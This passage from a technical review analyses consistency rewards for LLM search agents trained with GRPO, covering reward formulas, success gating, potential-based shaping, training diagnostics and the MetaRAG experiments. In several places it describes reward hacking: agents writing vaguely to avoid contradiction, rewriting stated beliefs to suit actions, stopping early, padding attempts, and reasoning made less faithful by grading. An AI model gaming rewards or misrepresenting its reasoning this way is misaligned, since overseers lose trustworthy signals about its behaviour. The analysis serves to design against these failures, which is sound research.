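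The headline gains for the likelihood method are larger, at 6.7 points in success on the hardest questions and 24.5 points in consistency over standard GRPO. But Chen and colleagues also removed the KL penalty, which holds the model close to its starting point, and that change alone gave 4.6 of the 6.7 points and about half of the gain in consistency. Their other variants show that more consistency need not bring more success. In one, the slowly changing copy wrote its own answer from the reasoning, and the reward depended on whether that answer was right. This variant had the highest consistency, 86.4% as judged by GPT-4.1, but its success on the hardest questions was 49.4%, lower than without any consistency score. Chen and colleagues attribute the lower success to noise from sampling a new answer each time.

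For resampling, the gain of 7.7 points came with RLOO, an algorithm that compares each attempt with the average of the other attempts at the same question. The three other algorithms gained only 0.9 to 2.0 points. Without the extra reward, RLOO did worst of the four and worse than plain imitation of the training answers, so much of its gain may come from making up for a weak start. Wang and colleagues also had people check 100 correct answers per benchmark, before and after training. On average, the number reached through unfaithful reasoning fell from 25.0 to 21.2 per hundred, but on MathVision, a set of difficult mathematics problems, it was still 56 after training.

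The judge's results need the most careful reading. Lin and colleagues report a gain of 7.5 points in accuracy for their full method, which also rebuilds easy questions into harder ones. This figure counts only answers that are both correct and consistent with the reasoning. Plain accuracy went from 61.1% to 61.3%. On the 2,114 legal questions it fell slightly, and the answers break down as follows:

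| Legal questions | Ordinary training | With the full method |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, reasoning agrees | 951 | 1,150 |
| Correct, reasoning disagrees | 285 | 42 |
| Wrong, reasoning agrees | 513 | 840 |
| Wrong, reasoning disagrees | 365 | 82 |

Consistent but wrong answers rose from 513 after ordinary training to 840 after training with the judge. The total number of wrong answers rose only slightly, from 878 to 922, so the main difference is that the reasoning now supports more of them. This makes errors harder to spot by reading the reasoning, which contradicted 365 of the wrong answers after ordinary training but only 82 after training with the judge.

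### How a scorer goes wrong

A scorer can only find a contradiction if the stated belief is specific. An agent that writes "let me look into this further" could then search or answer without contradicting itself. If the scorer treats such text as consistent, writing vaguely becomes the safest way to earn the reward. Hu and colleagues' neutral score reduces this incentive but does not remove it, since an agent that tends to contradict itself still gains by becoming vague. But in their experiment the share of neutral thoughts stayed between 1% and 3% with and without the consistency score, perhaps because the first stage of training had already taught the agent to write specific thoughts.

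The problem did appear in the exam experiments. Before introducing the judge, Lin and colleagues run a short first stage on 500 questions that rewards the model for discussing one option at a time, whether or not its answer is right. When they left this stage out, the model's responses became much shorter and it increasingly discussed the options together, even on questions that needed a detailed analysis. A judge has less to object to in simple reasoning, and Lin and colleagues interpret the change as reward hacking, meaning that the model found a way to raise its reward without doing what the reward was for.

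A weak judge makes this worse. Lin and colleagues treated the verdicts of a much larger model, DeepSeek-V3, as correct and found that judges with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters caught 21%, 40% and 94% of inconsistent responses. Training with the 1.5-billion-parameter judge, which left most inconsistent responses unpenalised, produced simpler and more superficial reasoning. If a judge regularly misses one kind of contradiction, responses of that kind score higher than they should, and training makes them more common. A judge that performs well on ordinary responses can therefore do worse on responses from a model it has helped to train, so it makes sense to check it again on those.

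Some scorers have the subtler fault of rating a turn by how well it fits the text before it. Kim, In and colleagues (2026) found this in *PAIR* while looking for a low-compute way to reward each turn of a tool-using agent. They wanted to reward correct turns rather than consistent ones, and planned to predict correctness with probes on the model's internal activations. The probes became much less accurate when an earlier turn contained an error, even though the turn being judged was word for word the same.

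Kim and colleagues then built a test from pairs of turns that follow a history with an error in it. The incorrect turn looks right because it fluently continues the error, while the correct turn looks wrong because it contradicts the history to repair it. In the bridge example, suppose the agent has already written that the engineer was born in Leeds. The incorrect turn would be "So the answer is Leeds", and the correct one would be "That passage gave her office, so I still need her birthplace". A scorer that tracks correctness should rank the repair higher. The measure is AUROC, the probability that the scorer ranks a randomly chosen correct turn above a randomly chosen incorrect one, so guessing gives 0.5.

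All three probes on the model's hidden states (the activations that represent the text so far) scored at or below 0.5. As reward signals, they would have rewarded continuing the error and discouraged the repair. A probe on attention, the part of the model that determines which earlier tokens influence the current one, scored well above 0.5. A single probe given both kinds of signal scored about chance. But on histories without errors, the hidden-state probes did better than the attention probe.

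PAIR combines hidden-state and attention signals in two steps. A fixed probe on the hidden state first scores how well the turn fits the history. A small second model then uses that score and the attention signals to correct the score toward the true label. When the history is sound, fit and correctness mostly coincide, so the correction can stay small. On ToolBench, a set of tool-use tasks, PAIR reached an AUROC of 0.813 at telling correct from incorrect turns, against 0.765 for a probe on the last token's hidden state. PAIR needs labelled examples only once, before training.

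The paired test deliberately contains only cases where fit and correctness conflict, so it doesn't show how often a hidden-state reward would mislead in ordinary training. The result may also be partly due to how the probes were trained. In the comparison of clean and faulty histories, Kim and colleagues trained them only on clean histories, which do little to teach a probe to distinguish fit from correctness.

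The consistency reward for a turn can depend on how much text the scorer is given. If an agent writes "that was her office, not enough" and then searches, it has acted on its latest belief, so a rule that checks only this turn gives full credit for the correction. A scorer that uses the whole history, as a likelihood score normally does, could give the same turn a lower score because it contradicts earlier text.

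### The score also trains the statement

An agent can raise its consistency score by changing its action or, as in the earlier examples, by rewriting its belief. Both routes show up in the mathematics of training. The probability of a turn is the probability of the belief times the probability of the action given the belief, so the direction of the update is

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[c]=\mathbb{E}\Big[c(b,a)\big(\nabla\log\pi(b\mid x)+\nabla\log\pi(a\mid x,b)\big)\Big]$$

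The term with $\pi(b\mid x)$ changes what the agent writes, and the term with $\pi(a\mid x,b)$ changes what it does next.

Whether the reward mainly teaches the agent to search again or to write "enough" depends on what the agent already does occasionally. Suppose that, after one search, an agent writes "not enough" 80% of the time and "enough" 20% of the time. It nearly always answers next, whichever it wrote, and searches again after only one in forty of its "not enough" statements. Then 2% of all attempts are consistent because the agent searched again, and 20% are consistent because it wrote "enough" before answering. Ten of every eleven consistent attempts therefore reinforce writing "enough". The outcome reward may counteract this if premature answers usually fail, but a lucky guess after "enough" receives both rewards.

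The published experiments rarely separate the two effects. In *OS-Oracle*, the match between reason and verdict rose by nine points, but the verdicts became no more accurate. This would fit a critic that mainly learned to write reasons to suit its verdicts. A designer can limit this effect by applying the consistency reward only to the action tokens. This removes the direct pressure on the belief, but the belief may still drift because the same parameters produce both the belief and the action.

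Training pressure on a model's written reasoning can make that reasoning a poorer guide to its behaviour. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI says it keeps the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers, away from automated graders. A consistency reward based on the chain of thought requires giving it to a grader.

There is still a case for scoring the match, because leaving the reasoning ungraded does not keep it consistent with the answers. When Lin and colleagues trained a model on legal questions with only the outcome reward, the share of responses whose reasoning contradicted the answer rose from 7% to 31%. Ungraded reasoning is of little use to someone who has to rely on it, such as a lawyer checking an answer, if the answer doesn't follow from it. In a small trial, qualified lawyers and doctors rated 50 responses per field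 on a scale from 1 to 5, and the model trained for consistency scored slightly higher on correctness, averaging 3.5 against 3.3.

Unlike a grader that looks for bad thoughts, a consistency score penalizes an agent only when its action does not match what it wrote. An agent that writes "I will guess" and then guesses gets full marks, so this scorer gives it no reason to hide the guess. The agent does have a reason to hide it if another part of the reward punishes the statement, or if the agent cannot easily change the action.

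As a compromise, the agent can write its reasoning freely and then state its belief on a short, separate line. The scorer reads only that line, but people or monitoring systems can still compare it with the reasoning. If the agent starts writing "enough" on that line while its reasoning still lists open questions, it is probably learning to change its statement rather than its behaviour.

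## Combining the consistency score with task success

Let $O$ be an attempt's outcome reward, either 0 or 1, and let $C$ be its consistency score, which ranges from 0 if no action matched the belief stated before it to 1 if every action did. GRPO uses a single reward per attempt, so the designer has to combine $O$ and $C$. The formula determines how much reward an attempt can get for being consistent but wrong.

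### Four formulas

| | Reward | What a fully consistent failure earns |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | $O+\lambda C$ | $\lambda$ |
| Weighted average | $(1-w)\,O+w\,C$ | $w$ |
| Success gate | $O\,(1+\lambda C)$ | 0 |
| Filter | $O\cdot\mathbf{1}[C\ge c_{\min}]$ | 0 |

Here $\lambda$ and $w$ are weights that the designer picks, and $c_{\min}$ is the lowest consistency that the filter accepts.

According to Yang and colleagues, fixed weighted sums are usual when a model has to meet several objectives. *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (2026) uses the plain sum, although its $C$ measures whether a model picks the same answer when the options change order. *The Good, The Bad, and The Hybrid* (2025) uses a weighted combination of four scores, one of which is agreement between the reasoning and the final answer.

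For GRPO, the weighted average is equivalent to the sum. Dividing the average by $1-w$ gives $O+\frac{w}{1-w}C$, and multiplying every reward in a group by the same positive number leaves the advantages unchanged. A weight of $w=0.15$, which Hu and colleagues used for their phone agent, therefore corresponds to $\lambda\approx 0.18$, and equal weights correspond to $\lambda=1$. The rest of this section treats the two as one formula.

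The success gate appears in *Thyme* (2025), which trains a model to reason about images. Its reward is $O(1+0.5\,C)$ plus a term for correct formatting. Qi and colleagues use the same form for their search agent, with $\lambda=0.1$. *StructReward* (2026) gives a consistency bonus only if the answer is right and at least some of the written steps match a reference solution. Apart from formatting, its reward is $0.25\,O+0.75\,O\,P\,(1+0.15\,C)$, where $P$ measures how closely the steps match the reference.

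A filter goes further and gives inconsistent attempts no reward for success. *Patch the Distribution Mismatch* (2026) trains a model to rewrite training examples and scores each rewrite 1 only if a rule-based check confirms that the final answer is correct and a judge model then rates the reasoning as sound. A graded version of the filter multiplies $O$ by a process score $P$. *HaPRL* (2026) uses this product, $O\cdot P$, to rank an image-searching agent's correct attempts by how well they gathered evidence.

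### One group, scored each way

Suppose that a GRPO group contains one attempt of each kind, and $\lambda=0.5$. Each cell gives the reward, with the advantage in brackets.

| Attempt | Outcome only | Sum | Success gate | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds, consistent | 1 (+1.00) | 1.5 (+1.34) | 1.5 (+1.35) | 1 (+1.73) |
| Succeeds, inconsistent | 1 (+1.00) | 1 (+0.45) | 1 (+0.58) | 0 (−0.58) |
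| Fails, consistent | 0 (−1.00) | 0.5 (−0.45) | 0 (−0.96) | 0 (−0.58) |
| Fails, inconsistent | 0 (−1.00) | 0 (−1.34) | 0 (−0.96) | 0 (−0.58) |

The sum and the gate treat the two successes almost identically, but the sum discourages the consistent failure less than half as strongly as the gate does. The filter gives an inconsistent success the same negative advantage as a failure. For example, an agent that wrote "enough, it is Leeds", searched once more and correctly answered York would get the same advantage as one that answered Leeds.

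A consistent failure still has a negative advantage in this group, but that depends on how many attempts succeeded. Under the sum, the group's average reward is $p+\lambda\bar c$, where $p$ is the share of successes and $\bar c$ is the average consistency. A fully consistent failure beats that average when

$$\lambda>\frac{p}{1-\bar c}$$

If one of eight attempts succeeds inconsistently, two fail consistently and five fail inconsistently, the success rate is $p=1/8$ and the mean consistency score is $\bar c=1/4$. Training then reinforces the two consistent failures at any consistency weight $\lambda$ above about 0.17. At $\lambda=0.5$, their advantage is +0.71. This threshold is lower for harder questions.

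### When every attempt fails

On a hard enough question, all four attempts fail. Say that two of them are consistent. Under the sum, the rewards are $\lambda,\lambda,0,0$, with mean $\lambda/2$ and standard deviation $\lambda/2$. The advantages are

$$\frac{\lambda-\lambda/2}{\lambda/2}=+1\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{0-\lambda/2}{\lambda/2}=-1$$

for any positive $\lambda$. A designer who sets $\lambda=0.01$ to be safe gets the same update from this group as one who sets $\lambda=1$. A consistent failure here gets the same advantage as a correct answer in a group where half the attempts succeed. With the gate, all four rewards are zero and the group contributes no update.

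Such groups are common in hard training sets. If an agent solves a question once in twenty attempts, about two thirds of its groups of eight contain no success ($0.95^8\approx0.66$). Under the plain sum, these groups train the agent only for consistency, on the questions where its beliefs are most likely to be wrong.

The cause is the division by the standard deviation. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the general problem with two attempts and two yes-or-no rewards, where GRPO assigns the same advantages whether the better attempt wins by one point or two. Without the division, the advantages in the group above would be $\pm\lambda/2$, so a small weight would again mean a small update. But when Liu and colleagues tried this on a small tool-calling model with separate rewards for correct calls and correct format, the model got the format right in 0% of test cases, against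 76% with ordinary GRPO. One possible reason is that the correctness reward spanned six points and the format reward only one, so without the division the correctness reward could easily outweigh the format reward. Their own method normalises each reward separately within the group, multiplies by the weights, and then adds the results. For the group above, it gives $\pm\lambda$ before a final rescaling across the whole batch. With this method, the model got the format right in 81% of test cases.

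A designer can also keep the sum and discard every group whose attempts all had the same outcome. On unsolved questions, this has much the same effect as the gate. The check for which groups to discard has to use the outcomes alone, since the total rewards in the group above differ. Discarding doesn't help in mixed groups, where consistent failures still earn $\lambda$.

Lowering the weight can have little effect even outside such groups. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues rewarded a 7-billion-parameter model for correct answers to mathematics problems and for staying under 4,000 tokens, which is much easier than being right. With GRPO, reducing the length weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers on AIME, a competition-level test, by less than half a percentage point, and only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect. They then gave the length reward only for correct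 answers. The share of overlong answers rose from 2.1% to 29.2%, so the pressure to be short had eased, and accuracy on AIME rose from 50.2% to 53.3%. On the four other test sets, accuracy stayed level or fell by about a point. Adding the same condition to their separate normalisation improved accuracy more reliably, raising it on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7%. Consistency may be just as easy to achieve as a short answer for an agent that can restate its belief at will.

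### When a worse behaviour earns more

Training compares single attempts, but over time it favours the behaviour with the higher average reward. For example, the search agent could behave in one of two ways. In careful search, it keeps looking until a passage settles the question, but it sometimes writes "enough" and then checks once more. It succeeds 60% of the time, with an average consistency of 0.5. In confident early stopping, it writes "enough" after the first passage and answers. It succeeds 45% of the time, with a consistency of 1. For now, we assume that successes and failures are equally consistent within each behaviour.

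Under the sum, the average rewards are $0.6+0.5\lambda$ for careful search and $0.45+\lambda$ for early stopping. They are equal at $\lambda=0.3$, and above that early stopping earns more. Under the gate, only successful attempts collect the bonus:

$$0.6\,(1+0.5\lambda)=0.6+0.3\lambda\qquad\text{against}\qquad 0.45\,(1+\lambda)=0.45+0.45\lambda$$

The gated rewards for careful search and early stopping are equal at $\lambda=1$. At $\lambda=0.5$, the sum gives early stopping the higher reward (0.95 against 0.85), while the gate gives careful search the higher reward (0.75 against 0.675). A filter has no weight to reduce. If half of the careful attempts and all of the early-stopping attempts pass it, careful search receives 0.30 and early stopping 0.45.

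In general, let the better behaviour have success rate $p_1$ and consistency $c_1$, and the worse one $p_0<p_1$ and $c_0>c_1$. The worse behaviour earns more when

$$\text{sum:}\quad \lambda>\frac{p_1-p_0}{c_0-c_1}\qquad\qquad\text{gate:}\quad \lambda>\frac{p_1-p_0}{p_0c_0-p_1c_1}$$

If $p_0c_0\le p_1c_1$, this never happens under the gate. Otherwise, the gate's threshold is at least $1/p_0$ times the sum's, so the gate helps most where success is rare. If both success rates in the example were ten times lower, at 6% and 4.5%, the sum's threshold would drop from 0.3 to 0.03, while the gate's would stay at 1.

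The independence assumption affects only the gate. If careful attempts have a consistency of 0.7 when they succeed and 0.2 when they fail, the average is still 0.5, but the gate's threshold rises from 1 to 5. If the figures are 0.3 and 0.8 instead, the threshold falls from 1 to about 0.56. The second pattern is plausible for an agent that often succeeds by double-checking a belief it has stated too confidently.

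A bound that holds in every case comes from assuming the worst. Under the gate, the better behaviour earns at least $p_1$, even if none of its successes are consistent, and the worse one earns at most $p_0(1+\lambda)$. The worse behaviour therefore can't earn more as long as $p_0(1+\lambda)\le p_1$, which is to say

$$\lambda\le\frac{p_1}{p_0}-1$$

For the example, this gives $0.6/0.45-1\approx0.33$. The matching bound for the sum is $\lambda\le p_1-p_0$, here 0.15.

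The same bound shows how much success could be lost at a given weight. With the gate at $\lambda=0.1$, the favoured behaviour's success rate can be lower than that of the best available behaviour by at most a factor of 1.1, or about 9%. At $\lambda=0.5$, as in *Thyme*, the loss could reach a third. With the sum at $\lambda=0.1$, the loss could reach ten percentage points, so an agent that solves only a tenth of its tasks could lose all its successes.

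These statements are about average reward, but GRPO's division gives some questions more influence than others, so the bound is a good guide to choosing the weight but doesn't guarantee the outcome. The success rates also change during training. If careful search reaches 95% and early stopping 90%, the bound shrinks to about 0.06, which is one argument for decaying the weight over time.

Published searches for a good weight fit a pattern in which the benefit peaks and then declines as the weight increases, though the rewards tested weren't plain consistency rewards. *Search When Needed, Proceed When Reliable* (2026) rewards a search agent for searching when its current knowledge is unreliable. The agent's answer score rose from 61.2 with no process reward to 65.9 at a weight of 0.2, then fell to 64.5 at 0.4. In *OASES* (2026), the best weight for another search agent was 0.6 with a 7-billion-parameter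 model and 0.2 with a 14-billion-parameter one. A weight copied from another experiment may therefore be a poor choice.

### Extra rewards that leave the best policy alone

All of this worry about $\lambda$ would be unnecessary if the extra reward could never change which behaviour is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a kind of extra reward with this property. The designer gives each state $s$ of the task a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, which might express how close the agent is to finishing. Whenever the agent moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, it receives

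$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

on top of the ordinary reward. The discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less, but training for language models nearly always sets it to 1. Adding up the extra rewards over an attempt that passes through the states $s_0,s_1,\dots,s_T$ then gives

$$\big(\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)\big)+\dots+\big(\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_{T-1})\big)=\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

because everything in between cancels. If every state that ends the task has potential zero, the total is $-\Phi(s_0)$. It depends only on where the attempt began, so no behaviour can gain on another by collecting more of it.

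For the bridge question, the potential could be 0 at the start, 0.5 once the agent has found the engineer's name, 1 once it has found her birthplace, and 0 after it answers. An agent that searches twice and answers York receives +0.5, +0.5 and then −1, along with its outcome reward of 1. An agent that searches once and answers Leeds receives +0.5 and then −0.5. Both agents are rewarded early for searching, and their totals equal their outcome rewards. The potential must return to 0 at the end, because otherwise the agent that answered Leeds would keep half a point for a failed attempt.

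A consistency reward is not potential-based. Two attempts at the same question start in the same state, so a potential-based reward would have to give them the same total, but a consistency reward is designed to give a consistent attempt more than an inconsistent one. A designer could make it potential-based by rewarding each consistent action and subtracting that reward later, but then consistency would add nothing to the total.

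The guarantee also has limited value for basic GRPO. *HarnessMDP* (2026) proves that, for tasks of finite length without discounting, potential-based rewards shift the average reward by a constant that doesn't depend on the agent's policy. GRPO removes that constant when it subtracts the mean reward of a group of attempts at one question, so the extra reward would change nothing. It can only help a method that assigns credit to separate steps. *TACO* (2026), which rewards changes in how well a tool-using model could answer, presents the theory as support for its design but claims no full guarantee, partly because GRPO normalises rewards across the group.

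Conversely, Ng and colleagues proved that without more knowledge of the task, any other change to the reward can make a worse policy optimal, except multiplying all rewards by a positive number. They traced several well-known failures to extra rewards of the wrong form. In one, an agent learning to ride a bicycle to a goal was rewarded for riding toward the goal but not penalized for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles.

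A search agent could do something similar if its consistency reward were a total over turns. Writing "not enough" and searching six times would earn six points, whatever the searches returned. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that repeated bonuses like this can favour longer attempts, and that even a one-time bonus can change which attempts earn more. Averaging over turns caps the score at 1 but leaves a weaker incentive to add searches. An agent that searches once in line with its belief and then answers against it has $C=1/2$. If it adds two more consistent searches before the same premature answer, $C$ rises to $3/4$.

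The success gate isn't potential-based either, so it still needs a bound on $\lambda$. Unlike the sum, though, it gives no reward for padding a failed attempt.

### What the gate costs

When an agent never solves a task, the gate leaves it with nothing to learn from. *VeriGate* (2026) identifies this as the main weakness of outcome-only GRPO, since the updates vanish on the hard questions where guidance is most needed. It does the reverse of a success gate, using scores for individual steps only where the outcome rewards are uninformative. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) trains first with rewards for partial progress, then with a success-gated process reward. Both methods depend on step scores that track progress toward a correct answer. A consistency score doesn't track this, so using it on unsolved tasks would bring back the risk of reinforcing consistent but wrong behaviour, which the gate was meant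 to remove. An ungated reward could still help an agent that has sound beliefs but fails because it answers too early, though someone would have to check that its beliefs are sound.

In *What Broke & Why*, an account of one practitioner's training runs, Verma (2026) recommends a softer gate for a search agent. It multiplies the bonuses by a factor that grows with the word overlap between the agent's answer and the reference. The factor is 0 with no overlap, 0.31 at an overlap score of 0.5 and 0.73 at a perfect match. Verma argues that smoothness keeps the reward differentiable, but GRPO never differentiates the reward. If the soft gate helps, it does so by giving partial credit to partly correct answers. It gives none on the bridge question, because "Leeds" and "York" share no words. Verma also notes that the gate fails on tasks where nearly every answer scores zero, and suggests first training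 the agent on worked examples or easier tasks.

Softening the gate may lower accuracy. *H²R* (2026) gives a correct mathematical solution a reward of 0.6 plus up to 0.4 for the quality of its steps, and gives an incorrect one nothing. It reports an accuracy of 45.65% with this hard gate, 41.30% with a soft one and 39.13% with none. These figures are consistent with 21, 19 and 18 correct answers out of 46, so the hard gate's lead may amount to only two or three problems.

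The other problem arises on easy questions. When every attempt in a group succeeds, only the consistency score distinguishes them. *ReCode* (2025) and *HaPRL* treat this as a benefit of adding a process reward, because such groups otherwise produce no update. But suppose three of four successful attempts are fully consistent, and in the fourth the agent wrote "enough, it is Leeds", then searched again and found York. The fourth attempt gets an advantage of −1.73 and the others +0.58. As in the group of failures, the weight cancels out, so these numbers are the same even at $\lambda=0.01$. Training then discourages the agent from checking a belief that was wrong. The sum has the same problem, because the two formulas are equal when $O=1$.

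A few failures in the group don't necessarily stop training from penalising a successful attempt that departs from a wrong belief. Suppose six of eight attempts succeed consistently, one succeeds by departing from a wrong belief, and one fails. With the gate at $\lambda=0.5$, the average reward is 1.25, so the attempt that departed from its belief, with a reward of 1, has an advantage of −0.5. At $\lambda=0.1$, the average is 0.95 and its advantage is slightly positive. A small weight therefore prevents the penalty in mixed groups, and discarding groups with uniform outcomes prevents it in the rest. However, discarding those groups means the agent no longer learns anything from questions it always solves.

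It is unclear how much damage this does in practice, because published comparisons of gated rewards report overall accuracy rather than what happens to these attempts. The gate also still rewards lucky guesses that follow the stated belief.

### What to log during training

The total reward can rise while the agent gets worse, so it is a poor measure of progress. In the earlier example of the summed reward with $\lambda=0.5$, an agent that switches from careful search to early stopping raises its average reward from 0.85 to 0.95 while its success rate falls from 60% to 45%. Plotting success and consistency as separate curves makes the switch easy to see.

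Something like this happened to Verma's 4-billion-parameter search agent, which was rewarded for citing evidence and other good conduct as well as for correctness. At step 1,000 the training score had risen to about 0.50, but exact-match accuracy on held-out questions had fallen from about 26.8% at step 500 to about 19.9%. Training later collapsed, and collapsed again after Verma doubled the permitted response length. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026), a video-editing agent's process reward rose while its outcome reward fell after update 30. By the end, 44.1% of its attempts ran out of room before finishing, compared with 0.3% with the outcome reward alone. Even a bonus that looks harmless can distort the total reward. For the search agent in *InfoAgent* (2025), a large bonus for finding relevant items raised the reward curve by about 0.2 because failed attempts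 collected the bonus.

The success curve should come from questions outside the training set. The consistency curve should include failed attempts, even though a gated reward ignores their scores. *HaPRL* runs its process judge only on correct attempts, which saves computation but would hide a growing number of consistent failures. Scoring a random sample of the failures is enough to see that trend.

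Neither curve shows whether the agent's beliefs were right. To find out, the designer can sort attempts into four cases, by whether the belief was right and whether the agent acted on it, and measure the share in each. Sorting every attempt is too slow, but a person or a stronger model can sort a few dozen at regular intervals. An attempt with several turns may contain more than one case, so the designer can classify it by the first turn on which the belief was wrong or the action went against it. If there is no such turn, the attempt counts as one where the belief was right and the agent followed it. Splitting each case by task outcome then shows how many attempts were consistent but wrong, and how many successes came from departing from a wrong belief.

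The number of steps an agent takes before answering helps distinguish several ways consistency can rise. In Verma's run, the agent was down to about one search per question at training step 1,000. The average number of steps can hide opposite changes on easy and hard questions, so the designer should plot the two groups separately.

| Consistency rises while... | Steps before answering | Probable explanation |
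|---|---|---|
| Success rises | Rise on hard questions | The agent searches again after writing "not enough" |
| Success rises or holds | Fall on easy questions | The agent stops searching once it has enough |
| Success falls | Fall on hard questions | The agent writes "enough" too soon and stops |
| Success holds | Hold | The agent rewrites its beliefs to suit its actions |
| Success holds or falls | Rise toward the limit | The agent pads attempts with consistent searches |

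It also helps to log the share of groups in which every attempt failed and the share in which every attempt succeeded. In those groups $\lambda$ does not affect the size of the update, so if they make up most of the batch, adjusting $\lambda$ will change very little.

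## Experiments on paying bonuses only for successful attempts

The arithmetic of gating predicts that an agent rewarded for consistency even when it fails may drift toward stopping early. Qi and colleagues tested this with MetaRAG, a method that rewards a search agent for acting on its belief only if its final answer is right. (In RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, a model looks up documents to answer a question.) In one experiment, they removed the requirement that the answer be right and rewarded consistency in failed attempts too.

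### How MetaRAG scores an attempt

The agent has up to four turns. On each turn it either sends a query to a search engine, which returns three passages from Wikipedia, or gives its final answer.

The agent doesn't write down the belief that MetaRAG scores. At every turn, Qi and colleagues run the same model a second time on the question and the search history, with an instruction to reply only "Yes" or "No" to whether it can answer confidently. They take the probabilities of the two replies, rescale them to add up to 1, and subtract:

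$$b_t = P_t(\text{Yes}) - P_t(\text{No})$$

The belief score $b_t$ is therefore 1 when the model is certain that it can answer and −1 when it is certain that it can't. A turn counts as consistent in two cases:

$$o_t=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } b_t>m \text{ and the agent answers}\\ 1 & \text{if } b_t<-m \text{ and the agent searches}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The margin $m$ is 0 by default, so only the sign of the belief matters. With a larger margin, turns where the model's belief is weak score 0 whatever the agent does.

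One of their examples of a premature answer resembles the bridge question. The agent had to give the nationality of a rock band's guitarist. Its first search found his name, Vivian Campbell, but not where he came from. Campbell is Northern Irish, but the agent answered "American", the band's nationality, despite a belief score of −0.36.

Their example of a needless search is less clear-cut. The question asked which 2004 film had made one of the actors in *Kong: Skull Island* well known. The first search returned passages containing the answer, and the belief score was +0.998, but the agent searched twice more and named the wrong film. It had focused on the wrong cast member, so answering after the first search would have been consistent but probably also wrong.

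The consistency score of an attempt with $T$ turns is the average over its turns, and the total reward applies the success gate:

$$C=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}o_t \qquad\qquad R=O\,(1+\lambda C),\quad \lambda=0.1$$

Here $O$ is 1 if the answer exactly matches the reference and 0 otherwise. Suppose an agent searches twice for the engineer's birthplace, with negative belief scores, and then correctly answers York with a positive one. It earns 1.1. If it guesses York after a single search, while its belief score is still negative, it earns 1.05, only 0.05 less. It earns nothing for answering Leeds in either case.

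Measuring the belief in a separate run, instead of scoring a written statement, keeps the "Yes" or "No" out of the text that training reinforces. Training therefore doesn't directly encourage the agent to claim that it knows enough, although the belief can still drift.

MetaRAG also changes how the agent chooses between searching and answering. On each turn, a program picks one of these actions at random and proposes it in the prompt. The agent must reason about whether the proposal is appropriate before accepting or rejecting it. Qi and colleagues call this verify-first action generation.

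### Fewer searches, but not more right answers

Qi and colleagues trained two small models, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA. They used GRPO with groups of five attempts, and tested the models on those two datasets and five others. Three of the seven (Natural Questions, TriviaQA and PopQA) contain single-hop questions, which one fact can settle. The other four (HotpotQA, 2Wiki, MuSiQue and Bamboogle) contain multi-hop questions, which, like the bridge question, require combining several facts.

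The experiments compared MetaRAG with three other ways of training search agents. Search-R1 rewards only the outcome. HiPRAG adds process rewards from a separate judge model that looks for needless searches and premature answers. GiGPO assigns credit to individual steps by comparing attempts that pass through the same state. The figures are averages over the seven datasets.

| | 3B: accuracy | 3B: searches | 7B: accuracy | 7B: searches |
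|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 33.6% | 2.45 | 39.6% | 2.61 |
| HiPRAG | 36.6% | 1.75 | 42.9% | 2.17 |
| GiGPO | 39.8% | 1.32 | 43.9% | 1.25 |
| MetaRAG | 41.7% | 1.60 | 45.4% | 1.74 |

The comparison with GiGPO is the most reliable, because Qi and colleagues ran it themselves and took the other two sets of figures from an earlier paper. MetaRAG's lead of 1.5 to 1.9 points shrank to about one point with Llama 3.2 3B (42.9% against 41.7%), with Qwen3-14B (46.5% against 45.6%), and with a variant of GRPO called DAPO (45.7% against 44.8%). With PPO, MetaRAG reached 41.1%. Combining MetaRAG with GiGPO's way of assigning credit raised accuracy to 43.1% for the 3B model and 47.0% for the 7B model. Both methods did poorly on BrowseComp-Plus, a much harder set of research questions, where MetaRAG's 7B model answered 3.49% correctly against GiGPO's 2.65%.

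These comparisons test the whole method. To find out what each part contributes, Qi and colleagues changed one part at a time in the 3B model:

| Version | Accuracy | Searches |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 41.7% | 1.60 |
| No consistency reward | 41.9% | 2.14 |
| No verify-first step | 40.4% | 1.38 |
| Consistency scored on search turns only | 41.3% | 1.33 |
| Consistency scored on answer turns only | 42.4% | 2.56 |
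| No success gate | 39.6% | 1.12 |
| Proposed action is always to search | 41.1% | 1.77 |
| Proposed action is always to answer | 41.1% | 1.62 |
| Proposed action usually repeats the last one | 41.2% | 1.46 |
| Belief measured across several layers and tokens | 42.5% | 1.77 |
| Verify-first step in training but not in use | 41.5% | 1.45 |

Accuracy was slightly higher without the consistency reward, at 41.9%, so the reward can't explain the agent's lead over GiGPO. It did reduce the number of searches by a quarter. The verify-first step contributed more to accuracy, apparently through its effect on training, since adding the same prompt to an already trained GiGPO agent lowered its accuracy from 39.8% to 39.3%.

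The two halves of the reward have opposite effects on how often the agent searches. Scoring only the search turns discourages needless searches, and the agent searched 1.33 times per question. It searched 2.56 times, and was right slightly more often, when only the answer turns were scored, which discourages premature answers. A designer who cares more about accuracy than about limiting searches might therefore score only the answer turns.

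Qi and colleagues also report that MetaRAG answers prematurely less often than GiGPO. A separate judge model, GLM-5.1, found premature answers in 30.1% of MetaRAG's test attempts and 35.6% of GiGPO's. But the comparison doesn't include MetaRAG without its consistency reward, a version that searches more and might answer prematurely even less often. The judge was also told not to count correct answers as premature, so both figures leave out lucky guesses.

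The best evidence that the reward taught the agent something about its own knowledge comes from splitting the results by type of question. These are averages of the per-dataset figures for the 3B model:

| | Single-hop: accuracy | Single-hop: searches | Multi-hop: accuracy | Multi-hop: searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No consistency reward | 52.3% | 2.05 | 34.2% | 2.20 |
| With the success gate | 52.1% | 1.21 | 34.0% | 1.90 |
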